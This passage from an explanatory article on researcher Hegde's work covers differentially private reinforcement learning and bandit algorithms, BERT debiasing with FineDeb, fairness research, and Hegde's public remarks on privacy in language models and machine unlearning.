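Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) reported less favourable results in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*. They used eight private methods, including Wang and Hegde's, to train agents on 24 small grid worlds where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards from each agent's behaviour. For all eight methods, the reconstruction error didn't depend on ε. Wang and Hegde's method also earned significantly lower rewards than the others.

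Prakash and colleagues concluded that these methods don't protect reward functions well enough. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence for Wang and Hegde's method. Functional noise wasn't meant for grid worlds, which have a small, finite number of states. The noise settings for the group of methods that includes Wang and Hegde's ranged from a standard deviation of 1 to more than 94,000. If that increase makes no difference to the attack, the attack may not have recovered much to begin with. Differential privacy is only guaranteed to hide small differences between reward functions, so an attacker may still learn roughly where the goal is. The poor rewards are harder to dismiss, at least for grid worlds.

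Much of the later theory protects different information. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026), for example, treats each episode as one user's interaction with the system and protects all of it, including states and actions. Its guarantee, joint differential privacy, limits how much changing one user's data can affect the final policy and the actions the system takes for everyone else. The limit does not cover actions taken for that user, because personalised choices have to depend on the person.

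He and Zhou also proved an upper bound on regret, the reward lost by not always acting optimally. The bound grows roughly as K^(3/5) over K episodes, so the bound on average loss per episode falls by a factor of about 16 when K increases a thousandfold. This was the first such result for private learning with general kinds of value function, as earlier ones covered only small tables of states or linear functions. Wang and Hegde had already allowed flexible value functions such as neural networks, but without a regret bound.

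Another approach needs no extra noise. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (2026) proves that the noise one algorithm already uses to explore its options also protects privacy. The result covers only finite tables of states. The proof also assumes that replacing one user's data leaves the states unchanged, so sensitive information in the states remains a problem here too.

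## University of Alberta and Amii, since 2020

In February 2020 Hegde returned to the University of Alberta, where she had studied biochemistry, to join the computing science department. She runs a research group there called FORT (Foundations of Robust and Trustworthy Algorithms for Machine Learning). According to its website, the group aims to design algorithms for practical settings that researchers haven't studied much. Its team page, which seems to date from about 2023, lists one postdoctoral researcher, Bingshan Hu, and three master's students who started in 2022. Two undergraduates spent the summer of 2022 working on games that teach people about fairness in machine learning.

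Hegde's university profile lists a master's-level course, *Responsible AI & Ethical Issues in Data Analytics*, which covers privacy, fairness, accountability and how to interpret a model's decisions.

### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

Hegde became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in January 2021, one of 12 new chairs at the university (Brown, 2021, *Newly named AI chairs will help advance game-changing research*). Chairs receive five years of funding (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*), so hers was probably due for renewal around the start of 2026.

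Hegde's CIFAR chair has probably ended. Hegde isn't among the renewals that Brooks announced in December 2025 or those in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026). Better evidence is that CIFAR's online list of current chairs didn't include Hegde in July 2026. Amii's profile and Hegde's personal web page still give the title, but neither is dated. As of December 2026, Hegde's university profile mentions only a role as a principal investigator at Amii. CIFAR doesn't appear to have announced an end date.

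### What a choice can give away

Much of Hegde's research at Alberta, often with Hu, is about bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option chosen. This is simpler than the setting of Hegde's Q-learning work at Borealis AI, because a choice doesn't affect which situation comes next.

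A hospital comparing treatments one patient at a time has to try each treatment often enough to find the best, but the patients who get a worse one are less likely to be helped. Researchers measure this loss as regret. If the best treatment works for 70% of patients and another works for 50%, each use of the weaker one loses 0.2 successes on average, so giving it to 100 patients adds 20 to the regret.

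Even if the hospital keeps its results secret, its choices can reveal them. Say treatments A and B have each worked for 5 of 10 patients, and the hospital always picks the one with the better record. The next patient happens to get B. If it works, B's success rate rises to 55% and the following patient also gets B. If it fails, the rate drops to 45% and the following patient gets A. Anyone who knows the earlier results can tell whether B worked by seeing which treatment the following patient gets.

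Differential privacy limits how much one patient's result can change the probability of any sequence of choices, so the choices have to be partly random. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, already makes random choices. It keeps a probability distribution for each option's average reward. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest value.

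In one common version, each distribution is a bell curve centred on the option's average reward so far, with a standard deviation of 1/√n after n tries. After 4 tries the standard deviation is 0.5, so an option with a poor record still wins some rounds. After 400 tries it is 0.05, and a clearly worse option hardly ever wins.

### Adding noise to the averages

*Near-optimal Thompson sampling-based algorithms for differentially private stochastic bandits* (Hu and Hegde, 2022) presents two private versions of Thompson sampling. Both add noise to the average rewards and then choose options using only the noisy averages, so the choices are as private as the averages. However, noise can make the best option look bad, and an algorithm might then stop trying it. To compensate, Hu and Hegde made an optimistic adjustment to the distributions the algorithms sample from.

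The better of the two algorithms, Lazy-DP-TS, also discards data. Algorithms of this kind update an option's average only when a new batch of results is complete, and they calculate it from that batch alone. Each batch is twice the size of the one before, so 1,023 tries, in batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on, produce 10 averages, and each patient's result counts towards only one of them. One patient can change an average of 512 results by at most 1/512. At ε = 0.5, noise with an average size of about 0.004 is enough to hide that change.

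Hu and Hegde proved that with Lazy-DP-TS, each of the worse options adds at most on the order of

log(T) ÷ min(ε, Δ)

to the regret over T rounds. Here Δ is the gap between that option's average reward and the best one. For a gap of 0.2, any ε above 0.2 gives the same bound, up to a constant factor, as a good algorithm with no privacy. At ε = 0.05 the bound is four times as large. It grows slowly with time, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

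No algorithm with this guarantee can do better by more than a constant factor. Other researchers had already proved a minimum on the order of log(T)/Δ + log(T)/ε for each worse option, and that sum is never more than twice Hu and Hegde's expression. The bound for their other algorithm, DP-TS, has an extra factor of log(log(T)/(εΔ)) when the gap or ε is small. For a million rounds with ε = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, this factor is about 5.

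### Using the randomness that is already there

Thompson sampling already makes random choices, so adding separate noise could be wasteful. Ou and colleagues showed in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private* (2024) that the unmodified algorithm gives some privacy without reducing reward, but the guarantee weakens with every round. Hegde and four co-authors set out to improve it in *Connecting Thompson Sampling and UCB* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences.

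They measured privacy with a variant called Gaussian differential privacy, which has a setting η (eta). Suppose an attacker sees every choice and wants to know whether one patient's treatment worked, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The guarantee makes this at least as hard as telling whether a single measurement came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on η, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess between the curves is right 50% of the time at η = 0, 69% at η = 1 and 99.9% at η = 6. For unmodified Thompson sampling, the proven η is √(T/2), or about 707 after a million rounds. A guarantee that weak offers practically no protection, though the actual leak may be smaller than the proof allows.

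The algorithm draws too many values. If it doesn't choose an option for 10,000 rounds, the option's average stays the same, but the algorithm still draws a new value around that average each round. With 64 results, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.125. Someone who saw all 10,000 draws could use them to estimate the option's average to within about 0.001. One patient can shift that average by up to 0.016, so the noise no longer hides the patient. A real observer would see only the choices, but the proof counts the privacy lost in every draw.

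The new algorithm, DP-TS-UCB, limits the number of draws from each distribution. Once it reaches the limit, it reuses the highest value drawn until the option has a new average. The limit is large enough that this value is almost certainly at least as high as the option's true average reward, so the algorithm doesn't stop choosing a good option too early. This resembles another standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a fixed bonus to options whose average reward is uncertain. DP-TS-UCB also uses the doubling batches of the earlier private algorithms.

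A setting α between 0 and 1 controls the trade-off between privacy and regret. For a million rounds, the formulas of Hu and colleagues give these figures:

| α | Draws allowed per average | Proven η | Approximate increase in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 212,000 | 651 | None |
| 0.5 | 3,480 | 43 | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 57 | 2.9 | 14 times |

At α = 0, the proven η grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds instead of the square root. This is a big improvement for extremely long runs, but after a million rounds it only lowers η from 707 to 651. The result at α = 1 is more useful because η stays at 2.9 however long the algorithm runs. Even then, the guarantee would allow an attacker to guess correctly up to 92% of the time.

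Going by the proofs alone, Lazy-DP-TS is still the better choice where privacy has to be strict. At ε = 0.5, it limits the attacker's success rate to at most 62%. For gaps below 0.5, its regret bound also grows with log(T), while the bound for DP-TS-UCB at α = 1 grows with the square of log(T). But the bounds leave out constant factors, so they don't show which algorithm earns more reward in practice.

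Hu and colleagues tested DP-TS-UCB on five options with success rates from 15% to 95%, averaging 20 runs. They mainly compared it with a modified Thompson sampling method from the 2024 paper, which can first try every option a set number of times and then draw from wider distributions. When both methods were set to the same guarantee over a million rounds, DP-TS-UCB had much lower regret at η = 2.9. At the very weak guarantee for α = 0, the older method did slightly better. Unlike the older method, DP-TS-UCB also has to be given the number of rounds in advance.

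A bibliographic list of papers by Hegde, as of December 2025, has no others from that year. It is too old to cover 2026.

### Stereotypes in a language model

Hegde's other main subject at Alberta is fairness. In a 2023 interview for the university's *Innovator Spotlight*, Hegde described this as group fairness, meaning that a model produces similar outcomes for people of different races, ethnicities, genders or ages and isn't more accurate for the majority than for a minority.

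*FineDeb* (2023), which Hegde co-wrote with Saravanan, Mullick and others, looked at a related problem, the stereotypes that language models pick up from their training text. The team worked with BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in missing words. BERT represents each word and sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning.

FineDeb has two phases. The first uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for the group they mention, such as "Christian" in one and "Hindu" in the other. The researchers built these from Reddit comments and their own word lists, which covered two genders, five racial groups and seven religions. The two sentences have embeddings S₁ and S₂, the two group words have embeddings W₁ and W₂, and training reduces the distance between S₁ − S₂ and W₁ − W₂. This is meant to ensure that swapping the group word changes the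 sentence's meaning only by the difference between the two words. If the model has learned to associate one group with crime, for example, the sentences may differ by more than that.

Changing the embeddings makes the model worse at predicting words, so in the second phase the researchers kept the new embeddings fixed and used more than 300,000 news articles to retrain the part of the model that turns embeddings into words.

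They used three tests of bias. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, so the ideal score is 50%. SEAT measures associations within the embeddings, and its ideal score is 0. StereoSet also gives a language score, where higher is better. The table shows BERT's scores before and after FineDeb:

| Test | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
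| StereoSet, stereotypes | 60.3 → 53.3 | 57.0 → 50.8 | 59.7 → 50.4 |
| StereoSet, language | 84.2 → 77.7 | 84.2 → 75.4 | 84.2 → 74.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 → 54.6 | 62.3 → 65.2 | 62.9 → 44.8 |
| SEAT | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.67 |

On StereoSet, FineDeb reduced stereotyping more than any of the five earlier methods in the comparison. A model that chose at random would also get the ideal stereotype score of 50%, so the drop in language ability matters. On StereoSet's combined score for stereotyping and language ability, FineDeb came first for gender and religion and second for race.

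The other tests were less favourable, with racial bias getting worse on CrowS-Pairs and religious bias on SEAT. Saravanan and colleagues argued that StereoSet is closer to real harm than SEAT because it tests the model's output. That doesn't explain the CrowS-Pairs result, since CrowS-Pairs also tests which sentences a model prefers. The team also suggested that the first phase may distort the embeddings, and pointed out that some differences between groups are legitimate. In "The ___ man went to the mosque", for example, "Muslim" should be the most likely of the religious labels.

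The experiments used one small model that can't hold a conversation, so they don't show whether the method would work on a modern chatbot and are now mostly of historical interest.

In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe studied models whose decisions change people's later behaviour. In one simulation, their method raised accuracy for a minority group from 54% to 67% but lowered it for the majority from 89% to 69%. In undated notices, Hegde advertised postdoctoral positions on training such models and on strategic classification, which deals with people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a model.

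### Public statements in 2023 and 2024

In the June 2023 interview with the University of Alberta, Hegde said that people were "ascribing too much intelligence or power to AI". Hegde gave the example of ChatGPT, which some people were equating with artificial general intelligence. In Hegde's view, developers had trained it for certain tasks. AI has become far more capable since then. By late 2026, models were proving long-open mathematical conjectures and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

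Hegde also said that people who see AI only as a convenience give too little attention to its other effects. Hegde wanted different kinds of institutions to collaborate on AI, so that the large companies that can afford the resources don't do all of the work. In the same interview, Hegde acknowledged that the field is hard to predict, saying that things that had seemed far off a few months earlier were suddenly here.

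Researchers usually ask how much accuracy they have to give up to make a model private. In a question-and-answer session with Amii in July 2024, Hegde suggested treating privacy as "an objective itself", so that a designer tries to achieve both accuracy and privacy from the start. The bandit results support this up to a point. Lazy-DP-TS provides privacy with little effect on the regret bound when ε is larger than the gap between the options, but the proven minimum shows that privacy must increase regret when ε is much smaller, however the designer frames the problem.

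Hegde also said that differential privacy as researchers first conceived it "doesn't really apply anymore" to large language models. These models can memorise training text, which may let attackers extract private information from it. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because Google trained VaultGemma, a 2025 language model, with differential privacy.

But the original definition of differential privacy assumes that each person's data is easy to separate from everyone else's. In text from the web, one person's phone number might appear in ten documents. If the guarantee covers single documents at ε = 1, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10, which is hardly any protection. Training with differential privacy can therefore work as designed and still leave widely repeated information exposed.

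The third subject was machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data from a model after training. A developer can retrain the model without the data, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. Hegde linked unlearning to "right to be forgotten" laws, which let people have their data deleted. CIFAR's profile of Hegde lists it as a research interest, though no paper in the December 2025 list has it in the title.

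Hegde thought differential privacy might help but noted that such work was at an early stage. If a developer trains a model with a strict setting such as ε = 0.1, any one person's data has little influence on the model, so there is little to remove. The guarantee weakens as more people ask for their data to be removed. For 50 people it is only ε = 5, which allows the probability of a given model to change by a factor of about 148, so the developer might still have to retrain.
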